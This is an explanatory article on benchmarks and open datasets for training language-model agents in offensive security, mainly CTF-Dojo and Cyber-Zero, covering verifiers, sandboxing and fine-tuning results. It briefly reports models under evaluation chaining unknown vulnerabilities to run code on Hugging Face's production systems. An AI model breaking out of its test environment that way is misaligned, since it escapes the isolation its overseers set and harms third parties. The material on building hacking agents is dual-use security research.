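# Open training environments and trajectory datasets for offensive cyber agents

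## How security agents are built, trained and scored

An offensive cyber agent is a language model that tries to find weaknesses in computer systems and show that an attacker could use them. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, repeating this until it finishes or runs out of turns. A company can use such an agent to find holes in its own systems before an intruder does (penetration testing), and an intruder can use the same agent to get in. At first researchers mostly measured what these agents could do. Since 2024 several groups have also built material for training them: practice targets, recorded sessions and the software that produces both. Much of it is free to download, in some cases along with the trained models.

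### One task, from text to verdict

A language model on its own takes one prompt and returns one answer. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a survey of 100 papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent by the loop it works in, where it observes the current state, acts, and reasons about the outcome before acting again. The model cannot run anything by itself, so it relies on a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and records the session.

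Much of the training material consists of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles in which the competitor has to recover a secret string, the flag. In an invented example, far easier than anything in a real competition, the task text states that a file called note.txt hides a flag of the form flag{...}. The model reasons that it should look at the file first and writes a command to print it. The scaffold runs the command on the practice machine and returns the output, iodj{zdup_whd}. The brackets fit the flag format, and "iodj" is "flag" with every letter moved three places along the alphabet, so the model writes a short script to reverse the shift. The script prints flag{warm_tea}, which the model submits. The verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, compares the submission with the stored flag and returns 1. It would have returned 0 for flag{warm_sea},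 however sensible the reasoning. The full record of reasoning, commands and outputs is called a trajectory.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the same loop as three operations at each step t:

(rₜ, aₜ) = Act(mₜ)
(sₜ, oₜ) = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

Here m is the agent's memory, r its written response, a the command inside that response, s the state of the practice machine, and o the output that comes back. In the toy task, m₁ is the task text, a₁ prints the file, and o₁ is the scrambled string. The scaffold's designer decides what Update keeps. The Cybench agent's memory held the first prompt and only the last three responses and outputs, so the model lost anything it had learned earlier and not repeated. When Zhang and colleagues added a fuller terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher and GPT-4o scored lower, so a benchmark result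 reflects both the model and its scaffold.

### What an environment has to supply

An environment is a running target with a task and a verifier attached. It has to start every attempt from the same state, because agents delete files and crash servers. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) runs each task in a Docker container, a sealed, disposable copy of a small computer system, because some commands that CTF tasks call for would do irreversible damage on a real machine. Resetting also has to work years later. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) stores ready-made container images so that nobody has to rebuild them, because older challenges need outdated versions of software packages. Lee and Brumley (2026) went further in *ExploitBench* and pinned every dependency they could identify to a fixed date, since an exploit that works today may fail after an update.

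The verifier must be correct, and the agent must not be able to persuade it or tamper with it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task, which proves that each task can be solved. In their example task, the agent's files contain a dummy flag, and the real flag is on a separate server that the agent must break into. Lee and Brumley let the agent rebuild and alter the target freely, then grade each submission against untouched copies in a fresh directory that is deleted afterwards.

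Ordinary software contains no flag, so researchers rely on sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler adds to make a program stop and report an error when it misuses memory. A crash alone is weak evidence of which fault caused it, so researchers usually add a differential check, which requires the input to trigger the fault in the vulnerable build but not in the fixed or clean one.

Isolation has to keep the agent's actions inside the environment and keep answers out of it. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that models under evaluation chained previously unknown vulnerabilities into a way to run code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Lbath and colleagues collected their trajectories without network access and with the reference fix out of reach, so that the agent could not look up what it was supposed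 to work out.

A benchmark can meet all these conditions and still be unsuitable as training material. Its tasks must be kept out of training, or its scores will measure only memory. It is also usually small, and it stores questions and answers, whereas a model learning by imitation needs the steps in between. Shao and colleagues recognized in 2024 that a captured flag could serve as a learning signal, but the open-weight models they tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) solved none of their 200 challenges and so produced no successful attempts to train on.

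### How trajectories become a better model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to imitate given trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Training lowers the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token after everything before it. The sum usually runs over the N tokens that the recorded agent wrote, its reasoning and commands, and leaves out the machine's replies, which the model has to read but never to produce. If the model gives the recorded token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds about 0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to the flag. SFT copies a clumsy or mistaken trajectory as readily as a good one.

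Attempts have to be selected before training, and the standard method is rejection sampling: developers collect many attempts, run the verifier, and keep only the successes as training data. Often a stronger "teacher" model makes the attempts and a weaker "student" model learns from them, but a model can also learn from its own successes. The verifier has to determine success, and Lbath and colleagues discard any trajectory in which the agent reports success but fails the check. Rejection sampling favours tasks that are already easy, because tasks the teacher never solves contribute no data. The verifier also checks only the final result, so detours and lucky guesses in successful attempts stay in the data.

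In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts during training, and the verifier's verdict on each attempt is the reward. The updates make the choices in rewarded attempts more likely and those in unrewarded attempts less likely, so the model also learns from its failures.

### Pass@1

Most of the training studies report Pass@1, the expected share of tasks solved with one attempt each. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a single attempt per task, in which the model always chose its most likely next token. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled three attempts per task. The estimate for each task is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so more attempts make it less variable without making the test easier.

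In 2024, Shao and colleagues allowed five attempts per challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have a Pass@1 of 20% but would score 67% under this rule. Early results on NYU CTF Bench are therefore not comparable with the later Pass@1 figures, and they make the older models look better than they would under Pass@1.

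### The five test sets

Five benchmarks recur in the training studies. The earliest is InterCode-CTF (Yang and colleagues, 2023), and NYU CTF Bench and Cybench followed in 2024. CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) and SEC-bench (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) are based on faults in real software.

| Test set | Tasks | Origin and level | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level | The agent finds the hidden flag |
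| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW student and professional competitions, 2017–2023; university level | The agent finds the hidden flag |
| Cybench | 40 | Four competitions, 2022–2024; professional level | The agent finds the hidden flag |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Past memory faults in 188 open-source projects | An input crashes the program before the fix and not after it |
| SEC-bench | 200 | Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs) in 29 C/C++ projects | For an input: the sanitizer reports the right fault in the right place. For a patch: the code compiles and the known input no longer triggers the fault |

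The three CTF sets differ mainly in difficulty. Cybench has the best measure of it, the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. InterCode-CTF is the easiest of the three, but *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) left out some of its tasks as unsolvable. Zhuo and colleagues dropped nine tasks from InterCode-CTF and eight from NYU CTF Bench that they could not set up, so both of their studies test on 91 tasks from InterCode-CTF, 192 from NYU CTF Bench and 40 from Cybench. The averages they report match those calculated by pooling all 323 tasks, which gives NYU CTF Bench nearly 60% of the weight and Cybench about 12%.

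CyberGym draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on random inputs and logs the failures. In the main task, the agent gets the source code and a short description of a known vulnerability, and has to write a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggers it. Human experts need about five hours for comparable work from public reports. The agent can get four levels of help. Level 0 provides only the code, and level 1 is the main task. Level 2 adds a trace of the crash, and level 3 adds the fix, so the agent works like an attacker who studies a published patch to attack machines that have not installed it.

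SEC-bench has two tasks, writing a proof of concept (PoC) and repairing the code. Lee and colleagues built it from 38,201 catalogue entries. Of these, 4,836 had usable bug reports, 898 had a working setup with a sanitizer report, and 200 were reproduced and fixed by their agents.

The scores in the original papers are out of date. In 2025 the best agent solved 22.0% of CyberGym. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, report 63.24% for their own model, a score that ranked tenth on the leaderboard on September 1, 2026. On SEC-bench, the best 2025 results were 18.0% for PoCs and 34.0% for patches. Lbath and colleagues have since measured 74.0% on patching for GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, on a subset of 150 tasks. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, present a successor to CyberGym with 920 vulnerabilities that covers discovery, PoC and repair in one run.

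### From testing to training

*Language Agents as Hackers*, the paper that introduced InterCode-CTF, found that the models of 2023 had rudimentary security knowledge but could not carry out multi-step tasks. A year later, the best result Shao and colleagues recorded in any category was 12.5%. Better scaffolds helped some models. EnIGMA, the most influential scaffold, gave the agent interactive tools, including a debugger and a connection to remote servers. It achieved strong results, but Zhuo and colleagues report in the Cyber-Zero paper that it did so only with proprietary models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

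EnIGMA+, a revision of EnIGMA, made large comparisons practical by running tasks in parallel, which cut the time to evaluate about 300 challenges from 1–3 days to under five hours. It also replaced EnIGMA's $3 budget per attempt with a limit of 40 turns, so models with expensive tokens no longer get fewer turns. On this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2% of the 323 tasks, and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of moderate size, solved 22.0%. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger open-weight model, solved 30.3%, so size accounts for part of the apparent gap between open and closed models.

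According to this diagnosis, the smaller models lacked practice, and there were no tasks for them to practice on. The CTF-Dojo paper by Zhuo and colleagues lists the runnable security benchmarks available at the time, and none of them had training tasks.

Software engineering already had one solution. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) packaged 2,438 real programming tasks from 11 Python projects, each with a working installation and tests. An earlier collection of 19,008 tasks contained only the finished fixes, without the steps that led to them or an environment to run them in. Making the new tasks runnable took about 200 hours of human work. Two commercial models then attempted the tasks, and Pan and colleagues kept 491 successful trajectories. SFT on these raised a 32-billion-parameter open model's score from 7.0% to 20.6%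 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real bugs, whose projects do not overlap with the training set. Performance was still improving as trajectories were added, up to all 491. The cost of sampling limited the number of trajectories, since most of the tasks had not yet produced one.

The recipe for training software engineering agents carried over to security better than the trained models did. On CyberGym, models tuned for software engineering solved at most 2.0% of the tasks. Security agents needed their own training tasks, which are harder to make. Lbath and colleagues point out that an ordinary bug makes a test fail, whereas vulnerable code has to pass every existing test and still be exploitable with the right malicious input.

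Groups have since drawn on three kinds of raw material. The first is archived CTF challenges, which include a flag that shows whether an attempt succeeded but often lack a working machine. Setting one up by hand can take an expert an hour. The second is writeups, the solutions that competitors publish. These remain available after the competition servers shut down and explain the reasoning, but they include nothing to run, so a model has to simulate the machine's replies. The third is faults in real software, which researchers either rebuild from disclosed CVEs, losing some in the process as SEC-bench did, or insert into working code themselves.

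## Running practice targets built from capture-the-flag archives

CTF-Dojo turns archived competition challenges back into working machines, lets two language models attack them, and trains smaller models on the attempts that succeed. Zhuo and colleagues at Amazon and Monash University released the paper in 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

### An archive made for students

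A CTF competition usually lasts a day or two. The challenge files often stay online afterwards, but the libraries and instructions needed to run them may be missing. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani et al., 2025) describes how pwn.college, a security teaching platform at Arizona State University, gets these challenges running again. The team starts from whatever build files the organisers left, uses competitors' writeups to help identify missing dependencies, and records each step in a note kept with the challenge.

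Those notes were one reason Zhuo and colleagues chose this archive over four others, most of which had patchy maintenance, inconsistent formats or only one type of challenge. In July 2025 they obtained 658 usable challenges from the pwn.college archive, drawn from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. Of these, 228 are cryptography, 163 are binary exploitation (taking control of a compiled program by feeding it input it cannot handle), 123 are reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and only 21 involve websites. They removed three challenges that also appear in their test sets, but several CSAW challenges from 2017 are still on both the training list and the NYU CTF Bench list.

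Other groups use the same archive as a test. According to Gupta and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has added it to the framework its AI centre, CAISI, uses to evaluate language models' cyber skills. A model trained on CTF-Dojo has practised on many of those challenges, so its score there would be weak evidence of how well it handles new ones.

### A language model builds the machines

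To avoid setting up each challenge by hand, the team built CTF-Forge, a pipeline that uses DeepSeek-V3-0324. The model gets the challenge description, a list of the files and the archive's note on how to run them. It first decides whether the challenge needs a server. A forensics puzzle may be a single file to examine offline, while a binary exploitation challenge usually needs a program that listens for connections. The model then writes the recipe for building the container, a configuration file that connects it to a network, and a task file with the text the agent will read. Its instructions vary by challenge category and forbid copying the archive's flag-checking files into the container, where an agent might find them.

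Zhuo and colleagues report an average of half a second per container, or less than six minutes for the whole archive. No language model writes three files in half a second, so they presumably processed many challenges in parallel.

The project README for *Training Software Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives instructions to download the archive and run CTF-Forge on it. A language model writes new build files for each CTF-Dojo user, so two groups may end up with slightly different machines, whereas NYU CTF Bench supplies finished images.

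### Fixed flags and fresh flags

Some challenges have a static flag, the same one used in the original competition. The archive stores this flag as a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the flag but impractical to reverse. A small program called flagCheck hashes whatever the player submits and compares the result with the stored hash. Gupta and colleagues wrote flagCheck for challenges that survive only as a compiled program with the original flag embedded in it.

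Other challenges have a per-run flag, which the environment generates each time it starts and saves in a file on the target machine. The agent has to get far enough into the machine to read it. Human players on pwn.college deal with both kinds of flag, and the instructions for one challenge are to use flagCheck only if the flag they find is not already in the site's own format.

For training data, a per-run flag is better evidence than a static one that the agent recovered the flag itself. A static flag may appear in a writeup that the teacher model was trained on, and flagCheck accepts the flag whether the model remembered or recovered it. A per-run flag does not exist until the attempt begins, so the model cannot have memorized it. Even then, the agent may have reached the flag by a route the challenge's author never intended. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and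 colleagues, 2026) objects that CTF-Dojo never examines the path to a flag before training on it.

Static flags can also be wrong, because people captured and encoded them by hand. Zhuo and colleagues found four such errors after noticing that agents kept submitting the same rejected answer. In one of the affected challenges, Blank Paper from ångstromCTF 2019, the agent restored the four missing bytes at the start of a damaged PDF, read the flag and submitted it in two formats. The checker rejected both, but a competitor's writeup confirmed that the agent was right. Such errors cause good trajectories to be discarded, but they don't let bad ones into the dataset. They are easy to miss because they show up only when an agent solves the challenge.

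### What the checks prove

For every environment that CTF-Forge produces, a script checks that the container builds and runs without errors and that any service inside it responds on the network. Zhuo and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, and 650 of the 658 challenges passed every time. They also manually tested the programs in a tenth of the environments.

These checks show that the machine is running, but not that anyone can get the flag. A server can respond normally even if the wrong library version makes the intended attack fail, or if the file that should contain the flag is missing. CTF-Dojo has no equivalent of Cybench's solution scripts, which check that the flag can be obtained.

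The record of human solves fills only part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues count 7,395 solves across 700 challenges, but 5,204 are in cryptography, which comes first on the page and which many students worked through for extra credit. The 168 binary exploitation challenges have 504 solves, an average of three each. Those players also used pwn.college's machines, which CTF-Forge does not reproduce exactly. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the archive lacked comprehensive testing at first and that they added manual checks later. The archive's newer pages, such as pwn.college's *LA CTF 2026*, describe the challenges as "verified as rehostable", which is a weaker claim than saying they can be solved.

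The best evidence that the challenges work is that agents have solved many of them. The two teacher models captured the flag in 274 challenges between them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with hints, solved 46.4% of the collection, or about 305. The remaining challenges may be hard or broken, and a failed attempt looks much the same in either case. Broken challenges do little harm in imitation training, where they only waste attempts, but in a benchmark they would lower every model's score.

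### Using published solutions as hints

The teachers were DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, both open-weight models. Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on training with their outputs. Each teacher made six attempts per challenge, of up to 40 turns each. In the early runs, many attempts stalled, often because the agent never found the right tools, and the successes were concentrated in a few challenges.

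To get more successes, the researchers gave the teacher models writeups of solutions, which the student models would never have. They collected 8,361 writeups from CTFtime, a site where competitors post their solutions, and matched them to the archive by competition and challenge name. Only 252 writeups matched, covering 150 challenges, or 23% of the collection. The researchers removed the flags from the writeups, and two authors checked that none remained. They then put a writeup before the task text and told the model to use it as inspiration without referring to it.

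Six models were then compared with and without hints. With hints, the average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217 out of 658, a gain of 7.4 percentage points. Only 150 challenges had a writeup, so the 49 extra solves equal about a third of the challenges where a hint could have helped. Qwen3-14B, the weakest model, improved the most in relative terms, from 12.9% to 21.1%. Of the two teachers, Qwen3-Coder rose from 23.9% to 32.5% and DeepSeek only from 30.4% to 33.9%.

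Hints helped less with binary exploitation, where DeepSeek's success rate rose from 12.0% to 13.5% and Qwen3-Coder's from 7.9% to 9.1%. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that writeups help most where a solution follows a reusable pattern, as in much of cryptography. Binary exploitation may also require more work after the idea is clear, because the attack has to fit the exact program and libraries on the machine.

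### Taking the hints out again

Before training, the researchers deleted all writeup text from the trajectories. Two authors then read a random 20% of them to check that the agent's reasoning did not repeat or paraphrase the hint.

Suppose the agent in the toy challenge with the scrambled file had read in a writeup that every letter was shifted by three places. It might write "as the writeup explains, the shift is three" and decode the text at once. A student trained on that sentence would learn to cite a writeup even on new challenges, where it won't have one, and it might invent one.

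Even after the hint's text is deleted, the record can still contain actions that depended on it. For example, the teacher might try a shift of three first, without examining the scrambled letters or mentioning the writeup. It chose that step with the hint available, but the student learns to predict it from the task alone. Nothing in the remaining record explains the choice, so the student practises guessing instead of investigating. A check for paraphrase cannot catch this because the problem is in the teacher's actions.

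Some of this may be useful, because experts also recognise common weaknesses on sight, and a student that tries the most likely one first will save turns. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that writeups are important for training, but their experiment counts how many challenges the models solved with hints. It does not compare students trained on hinted trajectories with students trained on unhinted ones, so we know that hints produce more data, but not whether the data are as good.

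### Changing the machine between attempts

CTF-Forge also varied the environment between attempts while keeping the puzzle the same. It changed network ports, file locations, timestamps and installed packages, and added code that does nothing. Challenges with per-run flags got a new flag each time.

With four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 169 challenges at least once in fixed environments and 211 in varied ones. DeepSeek solved 156 and 217, respectively. The gap between fixed and varied environments grew with more attempts.

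Zhuo and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that variation keeps the agents from overfitting to accidental details of a particular machine. That is a sensible concern for the student, which will learn from these trajectories, but it fits the measured result poorly because the teachers were not learning between attempts and so could not overfit. The other explanation is that CTF-Forge sometimes misconfigures a machine, and a new configuration gives a broken challenge another chance to work. This fits better, since retrying a machine that is broken in the same way every time gains nothing. Some of the extra solves may also come from the agents trying different things when they see different details.

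If repairs account for much of the increase, a fair number of the fixed environments were unsolvable even though they had passed the automatic checks. The experiment does not show how many, but Zhuo and colleagues could have found out by taking the challenges solved only in the varied runs and replaying those solutions on the fixed machines.

### From 1,006 successes to 486 trajectories

The two teachers produced 1,006 successful trajectories. If both made all six attempts at every challenge, about one attempt in eight succeeded. Most successful runs took between 5 and 15 turns, although some needed all 40.

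Easy challenges were overrepresented in the trajectories, so Zhuo and colleagues removed duplicates and kept at most two trajectories per challenge, following earlier work on software engineering agents. They also left out trajectories too long for their hardware to train on, which probably excluded some of the harder solutions. This left 486 trajectories from 274 challenges, close to the 491 trajectories that Pan and colleagues used for SWE-Gym. These totals imply that 212 challenges contributed two trajectories and 62 contributed one.

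The limit balances individual challenges but not categories. The teachers solved 141 of the 228 cryptography challenges and only 20 of the 163 in binary exploitation. Cryptography makes up just over half of the solved challenges a student trains on, and binary exploitation, probably the category closest to attacking real software, makes up 7%.

Using two teachers widened the coverage. Both solved 181 challenges, Qwen3-Coder alone solved another 44, and DeepSeek alone solved another 49. Students trained on both sets of trajectories did slightly better than students trained on either one. At 32 billion parameters, they scored 31.9% with the combined set, 31.3% with DeepSeek's and 29.4% with Qwen3-Coder's. Zhuo and colleagues credit the diversity of the teachers, but the combined set is also larger, and the difference between 31.9% and 31.3% is about two tasks in 323.

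### What the students gained

The students were three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues trained them by SFT on the 486 trajectories and tested them without hints on the three CTF benchmarks. The table gives Pass@1 in percent, before and after training, with the two teachers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 tasks |
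|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 → 53.8 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 31.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder (teacher) | 70.3 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (teacher) | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |

Every student model improved on every benchmark. The largest, at 32B, gained 9.9 points overall, and the smaller two gained 5.6 points each. (The abstract in Zhuo and colleagues' ICML listing still gives an older maximum of 11.6.) About half of the 32B model's additional solved tasks came from InterCode-CTF, the high-school set. Its Cybench score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but that is only five more tasks out of 40, and the untrained 14B model had already scored 12.5%.

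The trained 32B model also scored higher overall than either of its teachers, both far larger. This is possible because the student trained only on successful attempts, chosen from up to twelve per challenge and obtained partly with hints, while a teacher's Pass@1 reflects its typical attempt. The student overtook DeepSeek on NYU CTF Bench but stayed well behind it on Cybench, the hardest set, at 17.5% against 27.5%, so training did not give it all of its stronger teacher's ability there.

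Cyber-Zero, the same group's earlier project, reached 33.4% with a 32B model trained on 9,464 simulated trajectories. CTF-Dojo came within 1.5 points of that with about a twentieth as many trajectories. That count excludes the failed attempts that CTF-Dojo had to run and then discard.

### How far the recipe could scale

Zhuo and colleagues also trained the models on smaller portions of the data. Scores rose with the number of trajectories for all three models, except that the 14B model scored 19.8% after 100 trajectories, slightly below its starting score of 20.1%. The 32B model's score rose almost linearly, by about two points per hundred trajectories, and showed no sign of levelling off at 486 trajectories.

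More data is therefore the obvious next step, though the straight line covers only a few hundred trajectories and may not continue if the additional data come from challenges like those already in the set. The archive is still growing, with 861 challenges listed on pwn.college in May 2026, and CTF-Forge can convert new ones with little human work. But the archive already contained 384 challenges that neither teacher had solved. Learning from those requires stronger teachers, better hints or repairs to the machines, depending on why the attempts failed.

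CTF-Dojo did not use reinforcement learning or the teachers' failed attempts. Zhuo and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the natural next step, with rewards for capturing the flag or for partial progress towards it. The environments already supply what that would require. Partial rewards would matter most on the hard challenges, because a model that never captures a flag would otherwise score zero on every attempt, with no indication of which came closest.

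## Training sessions simulated from written solutions

Cyber-Zero trains agents without running any target. Zhuo and colleagues had one language model attempt each challenge while another, with a competitor's writeup in its prompt, made up the target machine's replies. The paper came out in August 2025, a few weeks before CTF-Dojo from the same group, and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

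### Turning writeups into tasks

The writeups came from CTFtime, but many were unusable in their original form, and some were little more than a link to another site. The team removed web addresses, dropped very short writeups and excluded every competition that supplies challenges to the three test sets. Excluding whole competitions is stricter than the approach for CTF-Dojo, where the group removed only three overlapping challenges. After this filtering, 6,188 writeups remained, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions held between 2017 and 2025.

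Competitors often leave the task description and file list out of their writeups because their readers already have them. DeepSeek-V3-0324 reconstructed these missing details from each writeup and extracted the flag, and the team discarded writeups without a verifiable flag. The student model is therefore trained on partly reconstructed task text, which may give away more than the original did because it was derived from the solution.

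### A player and a terminal

DeepSeek-V3-0324 then played both the player and the terminal. As the player, it received the task text and issued one command at a time in the format of the EnIGMA scaffold. As the terminal, it received the writeup and the flag as well as the task text, and had to produce the output a Linux machine would give for each command, including error messages. If the player opened a file, the terminal had to make up contents that fit the writeup and stay consistent with them for the rest of the session, which could last 40 turns.

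When the player kept making the same mistake or followed a dead end, the terminal could add a small hint between special tags, such as a suggestion to reread a file. Without hints, the player struggled to reach the flag, and far fewer sessions would have succeeded.

The player was instructed to present any hint as its own idea, but it did not always do so. In one session that Zhuo and colleagues print in full, the player responds to an empty screen with "You're right" three times, although the record contains nothing for it to agree with. The team presumably deleted a hint each time, and a student trained on this session learns to give the same reply to an empty screen.

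It is also a little unclear whether the player could see the writeup. According to the paper, it never did, but the player's published prompt includes an instruction to use "the metadata and the writeup as guidance". The line may be left over from an earlier version, since a player with the solution in its prompt would hardly have needed so many hints.

The prompt also instructs the player to make mistakes on purpose and to avoid finishing in fewer than ten steps, so some of the trial and error is staged. These instructions are there because a session written in one pass by a single model runs too smoothly towards the answer. Training on single-pass sessions lowered Qwen3-14B's score on InterCode-CTF from 60.4% to 34.1%, whereas training on two-model sessions raised it to 73.6%. After single-pass training, the model repeated the same command three times in a row in 54.9% of its attempts on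 that benchmark, up from 11.1%. The single-pass sessions were also shorter and contained fewer errors, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of having a second model.

### False replies and the four filters

A simulated terminal can print the correct flag even when the player's script is wrong. In the toy challenge, every letter in the scrambled file has been shifted three places forward in the alphabet. Suppose the player miscounts and writes a script that shifts the letters back by four. A real machine would print ekzf{vzql_sdz}, and the player would see that something had gone wrong. The model simulating the terminal doesn't run the script. Because its prompt contains the flag and the script looks much like the one in the writeup, it may well print flag{warm_tea}, and the player would succeed by submitting it.

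Every session had to pass four filters before it could become training data:

| Filter | What it requires | Effect on the false reply |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The player submits exactly the right flag | Lets it through, because the flag is right |
| Player's format | One command per response, laid out as the scaffold expects | Lets it through |
| Terminal's format | The correct status lines and realistic-looking output | Lets it through, because the output looks normal |
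| Comparison with the writeup | A language model judges whether the session agrees with the writeup | Might reject it, if the judge notices four instead of three |

The flag filter would have caught a wrong flag generated by the simulated terminal, such as flag{warm_sea}. The same check is much stronger on a running machine, where the agent normally has to recover the flag through its commands. The simulated terminal has the flag from the start, so a match shows only that the terminal printed it.

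Most of the screening therefore falls to the fourth filter. In the project's README, Zhuo and colleagues' first example of this check uses DeepSeek-V3-0324. If they filtered the training data the same way, the model that wrote both sides of each session also judged it, and may well have rated its own errors as plausible.

Such errors got through in the session with the blank screens, which the paper presents as part of the training data. The session is for a cryptography challenge from DownUnderCTF 2021 that hides the flag behind a home-made rule for multiplying pairs of numbers. The player guesses that this rule is equivalent to a standard one and writes a script to compare them. The terminal shows results that agree to the last digit, but they should differ because the home-made rule has an extra term. Later the player runs a script that turns six numbers into text, and the terminal prints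 the correct flag, which begins with "D", although the first number actually converts to text beginning with "Y". A real machine would have printed gibberish, and the player would have had to find its mistake. In their summary of the session, Zhuo and colleagues treat the false match as confirmation of the player's guess.

The student is usually not trained to predict the machine's replies, so it does not learn to write false output, but it still learns to continue with a method that should have failed. If the terminal instead rejected a correct script, the student would learn to abandon a method that works.

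Zhuo and colleagues give no error rate for the terminal's replies. The problem extends beyond security. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately language models simulate environments, criticizes researchers for training agents this way without having examined whether the simulations are faithful enough.

The team generated three sessions per writeup, which would come to 18,564. They kept 9,464, about half, after filtering and removing sessions too long to train on.

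### Gains across model families

Zhuo and colleagues used SFT to train eight models on these trajectories. Five were Qwen models from two generations, one was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and two were SWE-agent-LM models, which another group had already trained to repair software. The table gives Pass@1 in percent before and after training.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 tasks |
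|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 → 64.8 | 1.6 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 → 73.6 | 2.6 → 9.9 | 12.5 → 20.0 | 20.1 → 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 82.4 | 4.7 → 13.5 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 → 47.3 | 2.0 → 4.2 | 0.0 → 7.5 | 10.8 → 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.0 → 68.1 | 3.1 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 14.9 → 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 → 71.4 | 4.7 → 9.9 | 10.0 → 15.0 | 23.2 → 27.9 |
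| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0.0 → 46.2 | 0.0 → 4.7 | 0.0 → 7.5 | 0.0 → 16.7 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 34.1 → 71.4 | 4.2 → 6.8 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 12.7 → 26.3 |

Every model improved on every benchmark, so the data was useful despite the false replies. Qwen3-32B went from 71 solved tasks to 108, an overall gain of 11.4 points (Zhuo and colleagues' abstract in the ICLR record still gives 13.1). It then outscored DeepSeek-V3-0324, the far larger model that had written its training data, which scored 30.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still ahead at 37.2%, but its tokens for the tasks it solved cost $22.16, against $0.59 for the trained Qwen model.

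The software-engineering models did badly before this training. SWE-agent-LM-7B solved nothing. Zhuo and colleagues read its attempts and found that it failed to follow basic instructions, which they attributed to overfitting on software tasks. The 32B version could follow instructions but solved only 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for the untrained Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The researchers conclude that debugging and code completion skills do not transfer to security.

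The scores after training suggest a less serious problem. SWE-agent-LM-7B and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 16.7% and 16.8%, and the 32B models ended at 26.3% and 27.9%. If the software training had destroyed something that security work needs, training on 9,464 trajectories restored nearly all of it. Part of the problem was probably format, since the simulated sessions also teach a model how to use the EnIGMA tools. The other six models learned the tools this way too, so it is unclear how much of their gains came from security skill and how much from familiarity with the scaffold. Results for two small open models from 2025 also don't establish whether stronger coding agents would have the same weakness.

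### More challenges, or more sessions per challenge

To test the value of variety, the researchers trained models on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the challenges, with three simulated sessions for each challenge. Qwen3-14B's score on InterCode-CTF rose from 58.2% with a tenth of the challenges to 73.6% with all of them. The model scores 60.4% without this training, so training on the smallest set made it slightly worse.

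In this experiment, ten times as many challenges also meant roughly ten times as many trajectories, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Gains on Cybench were smaller, and Zhuo and colleagues suggest that unverified simulation may not capture the reasoning that professional-level challenges require.

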